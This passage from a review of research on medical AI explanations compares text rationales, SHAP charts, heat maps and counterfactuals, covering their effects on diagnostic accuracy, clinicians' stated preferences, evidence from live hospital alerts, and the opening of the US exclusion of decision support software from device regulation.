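| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. We would expect this pattern if some displays are more persuasive than others but none helps people tell good advice from bad. Text came first overall only because the AI was usually right. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding text gained 4.8 points when the advice was correct and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a weaker model, text would do more harm than good once the model's accuracy fell below about 58%. This calculation treats all mistakes as equal, although missing a melanoma is far worse than seeing a doctor about a harmless mole.

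Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, lay people gained more from low-quality text than from low-quality heat maps or similar images. When the AI was wrong, text also weakened the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. GPT-4V rarely invented signs of disease and more often cited real but ambiguous ones. For example, it justified a false diagnosis of melanoma by pointing out that the two halves of an unusual mole did not match. Because this was a fair description of the photograph, the diagnosis was harder for a lay person to doubt.

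### The physicians' results

The physicians had a harder task, giving up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph without a patient history or an examination. The main analysis covered four conditions that doctors diagnose less well on dark skin. Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time.

Accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with text, the smallest gain of the four displays. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. This is true of the averages, but the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 points in favour of text). The study therefore provides no evidence that physicians are more accurate with text than with the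 prediction alone, and it cannot establish that they are less accurate.

Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy in any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them, because a physician checks an explanation against existing knowledge, while a lay person uses it to form an opinion. Expertise may well help, but this result is weaker evidence for it than it appears, because the physicians had very few correct answers to lose. Even following all the wrong advice could have lowered their accuracy only slightly. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would show no change in accuracy.

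The medical students provide a fairer comparison because they did the same task. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they gave correct answers only on images that the AI got right. More students than physicians fell into this group, by about 7 points after statistical adjustment. This measure is also flawed, because someone who ignored the AI but could not diagnose any of the images it got wrong would count as deferential. This may help explain why deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw any advice.

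Text gave the smallest average gain in accuracy, but it brought physicians' confidence more in line with their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without the AI, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the language model and so thought harder about their answers. Confidence matters in primary care because it influences whether a doctor refers the patient to a specialist.

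The experiment also varied when people saw the advice. Some participants made their own diagnosis before the AI's output appeared. Others saw the output first and then reconsidered the image with the output hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, for lay people and physicians. However, the share of deferential participants was generally higher when the AI's output came first, by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people (not significant after adjustment) and by 19 points among physicians who saw text. Each combination of display and order had only about 19 physicians, so the 19-point difference amounts to three or four people.

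Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. But Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) note in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* that doctors in earlier work benefited from diagnostic suggestions that came before they had formed a hypothesis and gained little from later ones. The two findings are compatible if early advice has more influence, which helps when the advice is right and harms when it is wrong.

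### Text and heat maps together

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested text and heat maps, separately and together, with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each person read 80 X-rays, for which the AI suggested a finding such as pneumonia. Twenty suggestions appeared alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with text and 20 with both. The suggestion was wrong in 30% of cases. The same network made the prediction and wrote the text, in a style it had learned from real radiology reports.

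Across all the X-rays, no display was significantly better than another. When the AI was wrong, however, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate with text than with the two together. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text and 63.8% of the time, on average, with the other displays. They also took longer with text, spending 43 seconds per X-ray compared with 36 for the suggestion alone. Participants nevertheless rated text the most useful.

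Kayser and colleagues then had three radiologists rate how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. The ratings did not measure whether the explanation was faithful to the network. A wrong suggestion can come with a largely correct explanation. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs, the radiologists rated its explanations highly, and participants did worse with them than without any explanation. Poor explanations also sometimes helped participants notice that a suggestion was wrong.

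Explanations were therefore most useful when their quality matched the correctness of the advice. In these cases, participants who saw text and a heat map together were 6.3 points more accurate than those with no explanation, 7.1 points more accurate than those with text alone, and 4.5 points more accurate than those with a heat map alone. When they did not match, heat maps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, and the combination seemed to lower it by 3.9 points (p = 0.06). Text alone had no clear effect in either case, which suggests that people were worse at judging its quality.

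This is experimental support for informative plausibility, the criterion that explanations should look worse when the prediction is wrong. No heat map method met that criterion in the MRI tests by Jin and colleagues, so a hospital should check whether its own system's explanations meet it before expecting a benefit from showing both formats. The X-ray experiment cannot show how often explanations would meet the criterion in practice, because Kayser and colleagues chose the images so that explanations of every quality were well represented.

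### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Most of the experiments above compared text with a chart or an image, but Spitzer and colleagues compared three kinds of text. They recruited 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans. One group had no help. The other three saw advice from GPT-4, which explained its own answers rather than another model's output.

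| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw five options. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes.

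The instruction to reason also changed GPT-4's answers, which makes the result harder to interpret. The group with the reasoning received correct advice for 16 of the 20 patients, and the group with a bare diagnosis for 15. The reasoning group's advantage remained after adjusting for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But Spitzer and colleagues also ran a stricter check that kept only the patients for whom all three versions were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy was then 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with five options and 89.6% with a bare diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. This check discards the patients for whom the format might have mattered most, so it doesn't refute the main result, but it leaves the cause of the advantage uncertain.

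The evidence that GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists notice its mistakes is also weak. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed its diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw a bare diagnosis followed it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether its brief explanation was correct. Reasoning looks protective only when compared with the list of five diagnoses, whose first option radiologists followed in 63.3% to 80.0% of the cases where it was wrong. A list may make doctors less likely to think of a diagnosis that is not on it. These rates also come from few patients, since the version with reasoning was wrong for only four.

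GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those it advised, so a format can improve radiologists' accuracy just by getting them to follow its advice more often. When GPT-4 was right, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed its advice in 91% to 94% of cases, compared with 81% to 90% for those who saw only a diagnosis.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that developers should not show such reasoning to users as an explanation. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" resemble human deliberation, so readers may credit the system with understanding and defer to it. The paper contrasts this with a washing machine that predicts when its cycle will end. Its owner soon learns how far to trust the prediction by comparing it with the actual time, whereas fluent text encourages people to judge the answer by the text. The argument is conceptual,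 and the paper reports no experiment. It does not contradict the radiologists' improvement, because reasoning can lead to more correct decisions without faithfully describing how the model reached its answer. But it is a good reason to test such displays on more than four cases where the model is wrong.

### Why the results differ

Text explanations made lay people more accurate on average but made no clear difference to primary care physicians. They increased agreement with wrong advice about X-rays, but helped radiologists when written as step-by-step reasoning. The most obvious reason for these differences is the participants' expertise. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly.

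The same paper (2025) also describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which the format of the explanation did affect radiologists. The radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with those that compared it to typical examples, and they were largely unaware that the format influenced them.

Persuasive text can also mislead experts. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology doctors multiple-choice questions. After answering alone, the doctors saw a language model's answer with citations, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Unlike the physicians in the skin photograph experiment, they started with many correct answers, and they abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the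 48 cases where the model contradicted it.

| | Doctor saw supporting citation | Doctor saw no supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's correct answer after a wrong one | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Kept a correct answer when the model was wrong | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The doctors judged for themselves whether a citation supported an answer, so the table cannot prove that citations changed their minds. A doctor who already found the answer convincing may have read the source more generously. Still, these doctors were working in their own field, and they abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases in which they thought a source supported a wrong one. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) similarly reports that half of the 33 physicians surveyed trusted false AI diagnoses.

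The tasks differ as much as the participants. Distinguishing a mole from a melanoma has only two possible answers, so rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the other. In an open-ended diagnosis, a doctor who distrusts the AI still has to think of a better answer. Advice can help a great deal in such cases, as it did for the primary care physicians, and wrong advice may replace an answer that was already wrong.

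What the text explains also matters. In the skin photograph experiment, GPT-4V wrote reasons for a label from a separate model, and would have done so for any label it received. Readers can detect a wrong label from such text only if the reasons for it are visibly weaker. The X-ray network generated its text from the same image features it used for its prediction, which links the two more closely but doesn't guarantee that the text is faithful. GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning came before its own answer and could influence it. In the radiology experiment, the reasoning was never correct when the diagnosis was wrong, so radiologists could in principle have used errors in the reasoning to detect wrong diagnoses. However, the correctness of an explanation had little effect on how often they followed the advice.

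Finally, the language models in these experiments are old. Xu and colleagues collected their data in 2024 with a version of GPT-4V from that year, and the radiologists also used GPT-4. Current models make fewer mistakes, so following them does less harm on average. But they may also justify their remaining mistakes more convincingly, and clinicians who rarely see an error have less practice in noticing one. Some of the harm in the skin photograph experiment may come from the prompt, which told GPT-4V to justify the label and did not let it express doubt. A hospital could instead ask a current model to examine the image independently and report any evidence against the prediction. It would have to test that display separately, with enough wrong predictions to see whether clinicians catch them.

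## What clinicians say they prefer

Doctors in the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues rated text the most useful display, although they did worse with text than with heat maps when the AI was wrong. A preference is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helps. Preferences still matter to a hospital, because clinicians who dislike a display, or have no time for it, will ignore it. Interviews can also reveal misreadings that an average accuracy figure does not show.

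### SHAP, counterfactuals and rules

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that uses seven blood values to estimate the risk of decompensation. Decompensation is a worsening of heart failure that often puts patients in hospital. All 15 saw the same high-risk patient and three explanations of the same prediction: a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals and an Anchors rule with two conditions. The interviewers first explained briefly how to read each one.

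Twelve participants ranked SHAP first, two chose Anchors and one chose the counterfactuals. Ten put Anchors last. Participants liked the SHAP chart because they could read it quickly, and 14 said it helped them understand the prediction. Ten said it agreed with their own judgement. NT-proBNP, a substance the heart releases under strain, was the most important factor, as a cardiologist would expect.

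Some clinicians inferred things from the chart that it doesn't show. Nine thought it indicated something about the prediction's accuracy, but SHAP bars add up to the prediction whether it is right or wrong. One cardiologist would have considered the chart when setting drug doses, although SHAP values don't measure the effect of treatment.

Counterfactuals appealed to participants who wanted to know what to do next, and six thought the table could help them consider treatments. Others thought this use could be dangerous. One scenario lowered the risk by raising haemoglobin, which might prompt somebody to give an unnecessary transfusion. Another contained a sodium level of 155, which is well above normal and which no doctor would aim for, though a cardiologist exaggerated in calling it "incompatible with life". Six participants mistook the three scenarios for successive measurements of one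 patient, and seven found so many numbers slow to read.

Ten participants complained that they learned little of value from the Anchors rule. "I don't need the AI to restate it," said the internist. However, 11 could see a use for it, and one suggested putting such a rule in a discharge letter to a general practitioner. The complaint may be more about this particular rule than about rules in general, since a rule made from two familiar blood tests is unlikely to surprise a cardiologist.

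Clinicians in a larger American study also rated attributions above counterfactuals and rules, but by a smaller margin. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two health systems. Like eCARTv5, the model predicted deterioration on the ward, and some of the researchers had worked on both models. Its attributions came from integrated gradients instead of SHAP. Participants saw five synthetic high-risk patients and rated each explanation from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

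| Statement about the explanation | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood it | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Attributions had a statistically significant advantage, but only of about 0.2 points on a scale four points wide. When participants rated each type again at the end of the survey, the differences in all three ratings were no longer significant.

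Besides asking participants for their opinions, Brown and colleagues had them list the five features they thought best showed the patient was at risk. Participants could change the list after each explanation. On average, they changed 0.81 entries after an attribution, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual. This test favours attributions, which showed at least five features with a score for each, much like the list participants had to fill in. The other two types showed fewer than four features on average. The measure also can't show whether the new lists were better than the old ones.

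### Flowcharts in the emergency department

Preferences can differ between departments of the same hospital. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, recruited five infectious disease specialists and five emergency physicians in Pavia, Italy. Each judged ten real patients with COVID-19, for whom the software predicted either admission to hospital or care at home. They compared three explanations:

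- a SHAP chart for a gradient-boosted tree model
- a small decision tree for the same model, which a method called AraucanaXAI builds from cases resembling the patient
- a Bayesian network, a separate interpretable model that links the features through probabilities

The infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of their judgements. The emergency physicians preferred it in 44% and the decision tree in 36%. One emergency physician, who talked through the task aloud, said that the tree resembled the flowcharts emergency doctors have in their heads. Even so, he spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each tree. Each group had five people, so one or two could account for much of the difference between the departments. Pairs of doctors who rated the same patients also agreed poorly about how understandable and useful the explanations were.

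Most worryingly, the doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions, even though they knew that some were wrong. Bergomi and colleagues had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, so the doctors must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. The explanations may not be the cause, because nobody judged the cases without them. Predictions were also counted as wrong only because they differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic, and some of these patients were probably borderline cases in which either decision was defensible.

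### When text is one of the options

Unlike these three studies, Hou and Wang's survey of 32 American clinicians included a written rationale. The clinicians compared four ways of explaining a model's predictions of death in intensive care, which were based on admission notes. Two highlighted words in the note, one using LIME and the other using the model's attention weights. The third showed three similar patients, and the fourth was GPT-4's list of reasons for and against the prediction.

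Fifteen participants preferred the rationales and 12 preferred LIME. Nobody put the attention weights first, perhaps because they highlighted words such as "of" and "with". That leaves five participants for similar patients. (The paper also gives similar patients an average rank of 4 for clinical use, which would mean that everybody put them last, so one of these results must be wrong or refer to a different question.)

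Fifteen participants also praised the rationales as accurate. In the survey's coding scheme, "accurate" meant that the reasons matched what clinicians expected, so these comments reflect plausibility, not faithfulness. Showing similar patients was unpopular but increased trust more than either kind of highlighting, apparently because clinicians treat real cases as evidence. Several participants also wanted the rationales to include more evidence, such as confidence levels or references to clinical protocols.

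Some people who liked the rationales still had doubts about using them in a hurry. A third of those who ranked them first expected only minimal or moderate time savings. One participant said of the alternative, "Highlight saves time and we need that", and would have kept the rationales for quieter settings.

The psychosis study by Fong and colleagues suggests that clinicians want text and charts together, since a symptom chart with a written summary had the highest average rating for interpretability. But the four highest-rated formats all contained text, and their averages, which ranged from 4.08 to 4.32 out of 5, did not differ significantly. Participants may also have felt some pressure to give high ratings, because the questionnaire described the project as "very exciting" and invited them to become clinical advisers on the paper. An automated check classed about 7% of the summaries'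 statements as contradictions of the source text, which readers would have found hard to notice.

Preferences also depend on how software displays the same numbers. In an online survey about predicting which intensive care patients will need a breathing tube, 206 clinicians compared three displays of SHAP values spanning several hours. They found a heat map, which colours the values by feature and hour, more useful than a force plot or a bar chart adapted to show time. One cardiologist interviewed by Haas and colleagues pointed out that for several blood values the trajectory is more important than a single result, and an ordinary SHAP chart doesn't show that trajectory.

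### Features that clinicians cannot check

SHAP's popularity among cardiologists depends on their familiarity with the features. In interviews between 2022 and 2024, thirteen clinicians in Austria, Germany and Italy discussed a planned tool that would analyse lung cancer patients' PET/CT scans to detect early cachexia, a dangerous loss of muscle and often fat. Seven called an explanation essential and four called it nice to have. The clinicians most often asked for a list of the features behind the decision.

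The interviewers then showed them such a list, with SHAP values for an imaginary patient. Its features were measurements of tissues and organs, including fat under the skin, the pancreas and a muscle that runs from the spine to the thigh. Ten of the 13 said they could not use it to judge whether the recommendation was valid. The two who could were specialists in nuclear medicine, who work with such scans but do not treat patients. Oncologists and palliative care doctors, who would have to discuss the result with patients, could not check the reasons for it.

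The clinicians wanted a feature list until they had to use one, so asking them what they wanted would not have revealed this problem. Asking whether they understood the list would not have been enough either, because seven said they were familiar with the features, but further questions showed that some knew little more than the names.

### When two explanations disagree

A hospital that offers several explanations can expect them to conflict, as they often did in tests by Brankovic and colleagues. To study how clinicians react to such conflicts, Rahman (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*.

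The participants saw two patients whose deterioration a tool had correctly predicted. For each patient, the screen listed the top three factors from each of two explanation methods. For the first patient, one method ranked the vital sign that set off the alarm first, and the other left it out. For the second, both methods listed that vital sign but ranked it differently.

The disagreement bothered few participants. Six said that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Twelve saw an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, to be weighed with everything else they knew. One senior doctor pointed out that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. This attitude is reasonable if the explanation is meant only to bring someone to the bedside, where the nurse will check all the vital signs anyway.

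Three participants, however, thought that ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and the same senior doctor said that information out of context might be enough "to make me less certain". For 12 of the 14 participants, trust depended on whether the tool agreed with their own thinking. A doctor in neonatal care found one method more sensible than the other because "it fits with my ground truth". A clinician who chooses between explanations this way will pick the one that seems more plausible, which may not be the one more faithful to the model.

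Because both predictions were correct, the interviews cannot show what clinicians would do when explanations conflict and the prediction is wrong. Conflicts matter most in that case, because if only one explanation reveals a fault in the prediction, a clinician who ignored the disagreement would miss the error.

### Experience and profession

Rahman also concludes that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and less once clinicians have learned from experience how often it is right. This is plausible, and 11 participants said that trust would come from repeated use and consistent results. But each was interviewed only once, and none reported having used an AI-driven decision support tool. The conclusion is therefore an untested prediction about how their needs would change.

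Only two of the 14 said that the need for explanations depends on a clinician's experience. One, a senior nurse, thought that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. In Pavia, the doctors with more years of experience tended to agree more often with the predictions, half of which were wrong. Ten doctors are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a reason not to assume that senior staff can do without safeguards.

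Nurses and physicians may also want explanations for different reasons. In the survey by Brown and colleagues, physicians considered explanations more important after seeing them than before, while nurses' opinions did not change. The researchers suggest that nurses more often follow set protocols, which an explanation is unlikely to alter. They cite earlier work by Barda and colleagues, in which physicians wanted insight into the patient's condition and nurses wanted information they could act on directly.

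Clinicians and the people who build these systems also differ in what they focus on. Mingels (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, analysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use the output and what to do about it, and their needs varied with their role and setting. The experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance figures.

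### Why the rankings conflict

| Study | Participants | Model's input | Options | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haas and colleagues | 15, mostly cardiologists | Seven blood values | SHAP, counterfactuals, Anchors | SHAP (12 of 15) |
| Brown and colleagues | 39 nurses and physicians | Ward data over time | Integrated gradients, counterfactuals, Anchors | Integrated gradients |
| Bergomi and colleagues | 10 hospital doctors | Clinical data and X-ray findings | SHAP, decision tree, Bayesian network | SHAP (58% of judgements) |
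| Hou and Wang | 32, mostly nurses | Admission notes | LIME, attention, similar patients, rationales | Rationales (15 of 32) |
| Fong and colleagues | 28 mental health staff | Interview transcripts | Seven displays, most using SHAP | Symptom chart with summary |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two groups chose from different options. The cardiologists could not choose a written rationale, and the clinicians who liked rationales could not choose SHAP. Both groups might have ranked the methods in the same order if they had seen all of them.

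Preferences also depend on the type of data. A SHAP bar chart came first in the heart failure study, but one showing single words had the lowest rating in the psychosis study. A cardiologist can interpret a bar labelled "NT-proBNP", but a single word from a long interview means little to a psychiatrist without the sentence around it. A written rationale can connect scattered facts in an admission note, but it has less to add to a list of seven blood values.

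Researchers also tend to remove bad examples before participants see them. Hou and Wang checked that their examples contained nothing obviously incorrect or irrelevant, and two senior cardiologists reviewed the explanations in the heart failure study for plausibility. This screening is sensible for comparing formats, but it hides how each method fails. A language model's worst fault is inventing a finding, and participants who never see this cannot take it into account. SHAP also benefits, because a reviewer might reject a chart whose longest bar is for an administrative factor such as length of stay. Brankovic and colleagues often found such a factor ranked first.

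Some differences may be due to chance. If the 27 clinicians who chose either rationales or LIME had each chosen by coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 12 would occur about 70% of the time. The cardiologists' preference for SHAP is much clearer. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would rank it first runs from 52% to 96%, and the researchers recruited their participants through professional contacts.

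Preferences vary just as much in medical imaging. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 18 studies that asked clinicians to compare methods. Fourteen identified a clear preference, but for different methods. In the largest study, clinicians preferred counterfactuals to LIME, while radiologists who assessed explanations of prostate scans rated every method poorly. Clinicians said that explanations were useful in 20 of the review's 22 assessments of usefulness, so asking whether an explanation is useful does little to help choose between methods. The measured effects on decisions are far less consistent than these ratings.

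### A summary first, with detail on request

Many clinicians want more than one type of explanation. Eight of the 15 people in the heart failure interviews wanted a combination of methods, and 18 of the 39 in the American survey wanted to see several types together. Clinicians also want explanations to be short. In the American survey, 30 of 39 preferred an attribution chart that showed only the top few features, and half of the Australian intensive care staff asked for explanations that were simple, concise and optional.

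A layered design tries to satisfy both wishes by showing a brief explanation first and more detail on request. Haas and colleagues propose the following version:

1. The screen shows the risk with a SHAP chart, which is often enough for a routine follow-up.
2. If the prediction looks doubtful or the stakes are high, one click opens the counterfactuals.
3. An Anchors rule is available where a simple threshold would help.

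They did not test this layered design. Their participants looked at static explanations one after another, so nobody had to decide whether to open the next layer. Participants in the American survey also saw the explanation types one at a time. Kayser and colleagues tested text combined with heat maps on X-rays, but showed both at once.

The design relies on clinicians to notice when they need the second layer. If a wrong prediction comes with a plausible SHAP chart, they have no reason to open it. The doctors in Pavia had three explanations and still accepted most of the wrong predictions. The breast ultrasound experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues suggests that more detail may not help clinicians who do open the second layer, either.

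The layers can also appear to contradict each other. In the heart failure study, NT-proBNP was the most important factor in the SHAP chart, but one cardiologist read the counterfactual table as showing that raising haemoglobin would reduce the risk more than lowering NT-proBNP. Both can be true of the same model, because SHAP shows how much each factor contributed to a prediction, while counterfactuals show how the prediction would change if those factors had different values. A doctor who opens the second layer to settle a doubt may not know this, so the screen should state what each layer shows.

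A proper test would compare the layered screen with the SHAP chart alone and with a prediction with no explanation. It would need enough wrong predictions to show whether clinicians open the second layer when they need it, and whether they then change their minds.

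## Explanations in hospital use, and what the law requires

Clinicians in the interviews and experiments above looked at explanations because researchers had asked them to. On a working ward, alerts interrupt people who are busy with something else, and they may never click to see an explanation. Few studies have examined how explanations are used in live care, and many developers publish explanations without asking any clinician about them.

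### What the reviews count

Gambetti and colleagues surveyed 31 human evaluations. According to their summary table, 28 used a post-hoc method and 12 used SHAP. They also write that over 80% used "post-hoc, model-agnostic" methods, but the table lists only 20 as model-agnostic. The survey covered only leading conferences and journals, so even some of the field's better studies had small samples.

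In the table, clinicians' perceptions were positive in 20 studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none. Most of these studies used surveys, interviews or think-aloud sessions. Because none of the 31 evaluations was negative, a favourable result is weak evidence for any particular method.

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* shows that many studies fall short of even this standard. The reviewers searched five databases in May 2024, narrowed the results to 274 papers on healthcare applications, and kept 82. Of the rest, 84 had no study with users, 39 did not evaluate the explanation, 19 used a simulated AI instead of a trained model, and 18 tested the system on people without the relevant knowledge. The search required terms such as "user", "experiment" or "evaluation", so untested explanations are probably more common in the wider literature than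 among these 274 papers.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence For The Detection and Characterisation of Stage B Heart Failure* (Salih, Brady and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of stage B heart failure, in which the heart has an abnormal structure or function but the patient has no symptoms yet. SHAP was by far the most common explanation method. Ten studies did not formally evaluate their explanations, seven compared them with the medical literature, and three used computational or statistical checks.

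Comparing explanations with the literature measures only their plausibility. Salih and colleagues also found that only four of the 20 studies tested their model on outside data, and only one of those four reported that the SHAP patterns stayed similar on that data. None of the studies compared explanations between men and women or between ethnic groups, so a hospital cannot tell from them whether the explanations hold for all its patients.

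In a 2024 review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues found ten studies that measured whether explanations affected clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five, did not change in three, and depended on the type or quality of the explanation in two. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one included only two physicians.

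Researchers know least about what happens after a hospital installs a decision support system. *Evaluating explanation performance for clinical decision support systems for non-imaging data* (Roychowdhury, Lanfranchi and Mazumdar, 2025) reports that research on explanations has grown since 2023, but lists the usability of explanations and their integration into clinical work among the neglected topics.

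### Alerts in live care

There is stronger evidence that live alerts can help patients than that the explanations given with them do. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises an evaluation by Nahass and colleagues of software that automatically calls a hospital's rapid response team. The automatic calls were associated with more team activations and fewer inpatient deaths. Because the software made the calls, no explanation could have influenced the decision to call. An explanation might still have helped the team decide what to do at the bedside, but extra visits to sick patients would account for the lower mortality more simply.

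A second summary, Xi's *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes a triage tool that Taylor and colleagues evaluated. With the tool, nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. These results are for the whole tool, so they cannot show how much any one part of the display contributed.

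How a tool fits into clinical work seems to matter a great deal. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, found a clear difference between systems that hospitals had built into clinical workflows and those that only delivered passive alerts. In one US study of 6,848 pneumonia patients, by Dean and colleagues, the adjusted odds of death within 30 days were 38% lower with decision support. In another, by Manz and colleagues, a machine-learning model prompted clinicians to talk with seriously ill patients about their care, and the share of patients with a documented conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%.

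A clinician prompted to hold a conversation has one definite action to take. A nurse who sees only a "high risk" alert has to work out what to do, and a list of contributing features may not make that clear either. Hospitals may therefore improve outcomes more by specifying who responds to an alert, and how, than by adding a chart of those features.

Some live tools do give reasons. COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model, lists the features that contributed most to its alert. Whether such a list helps depends on a comparison that few hospitals make:

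| Comparison | What could explain a difference in outcomes |
|---|---|
| Before and after a hospital introduces an alert with reasons | The alert, the reasons, staff training or anything else that changed over time |
| Random assignment to usual care or an alert with reasons | The alert and the reasons together |
| Random assignment to an alert alone or an alert with reasons | The reasons |

Only the last comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, and it needs many patients because the expected effect is small. If 10% of patients who trigger an alert died in hospital and adding explanations lowered this to 9%, a trial would need about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If explanations lowered mortality only to 9.5%, the trial would need about 55,000 patients in each group.

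Randomizing individual patients also creates a problem, because a nurse who sees explanations for one patient may apply what she learns to the next. Randomizing whole wards avoids this but requires still more patients, because patients on the same ward tend to be similar. A trial could be smaller if it measured something closer to the decision, such as how soon a doctor examines the patient or how often staff escalate care after a false alarm. These measures would miss some benefits and harms, but they would show whether explanations change what staff do, which mortality figures from existing deployments do not show.

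### How often staff look

An explanation can affect a decision only if somebody reads it. The best figure on how many people do comes from outside clinical decision-making. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that planned shifts for 156 nurses at a teaching hospital in Taiwan and offered them SHAP explanations. The researchers counted how many nurses viewed an explanation at least once per scheduling cycle.

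Eighty-two of the 156 nurses (53%) regularly viewed the system's reasons, with "regularly" meaning at least once a cycle, a low threshold. By the third month, 148 nurses had adopted the system, so at least 66 used it without regularly viewing its reasons. These nurses had a personal interest in the result and could look when they had time. Staff might look less often at explanations of ward alerts, which arrive throughout the shift, or more often if the reasons appear inside the alert and need no click. The study did not test whether the nurses could interpret what they saw.

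Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a study by Naiseh and colleagues of how physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs used explanations. Some skipped the explanations because they were not interested, thought reading would delay the decision, or found the content redundant, complex or irrelevant to the case. Others read them but misunderstood them, or used them only to confirm what they already thought. Naiseh and colleagues proposed adding friction, such as a step in which the clinician confirms the decision before it takes effect.

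An extra step could make clinicians reconsider a prescription that can wait a minute. On a ward, the same step would take time at every false alarm, and staff might learn to click through it. A hospital can easily check for this by logging how often staff open explanations and whether the rate falls over the first months. The log would not show whether the explanations help the staff who open them, but if the rate is near zero, they can't be helping much.

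### The US test of independent review

Neither US nor EU law requires hospitals to use SHAP, heat maps or any other named method. But in the US, letting a clinician review the basis of a recommendation can help keep software outside medical device regulation. In the EU, systems that the law already treats as high-risk must be transparent.

The US rule comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, which excludes some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its reading of the rule in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 29 January. The guidance itself is not binding. To qualify for the exclusion, software has to meet all four of the Act's criteria:

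1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

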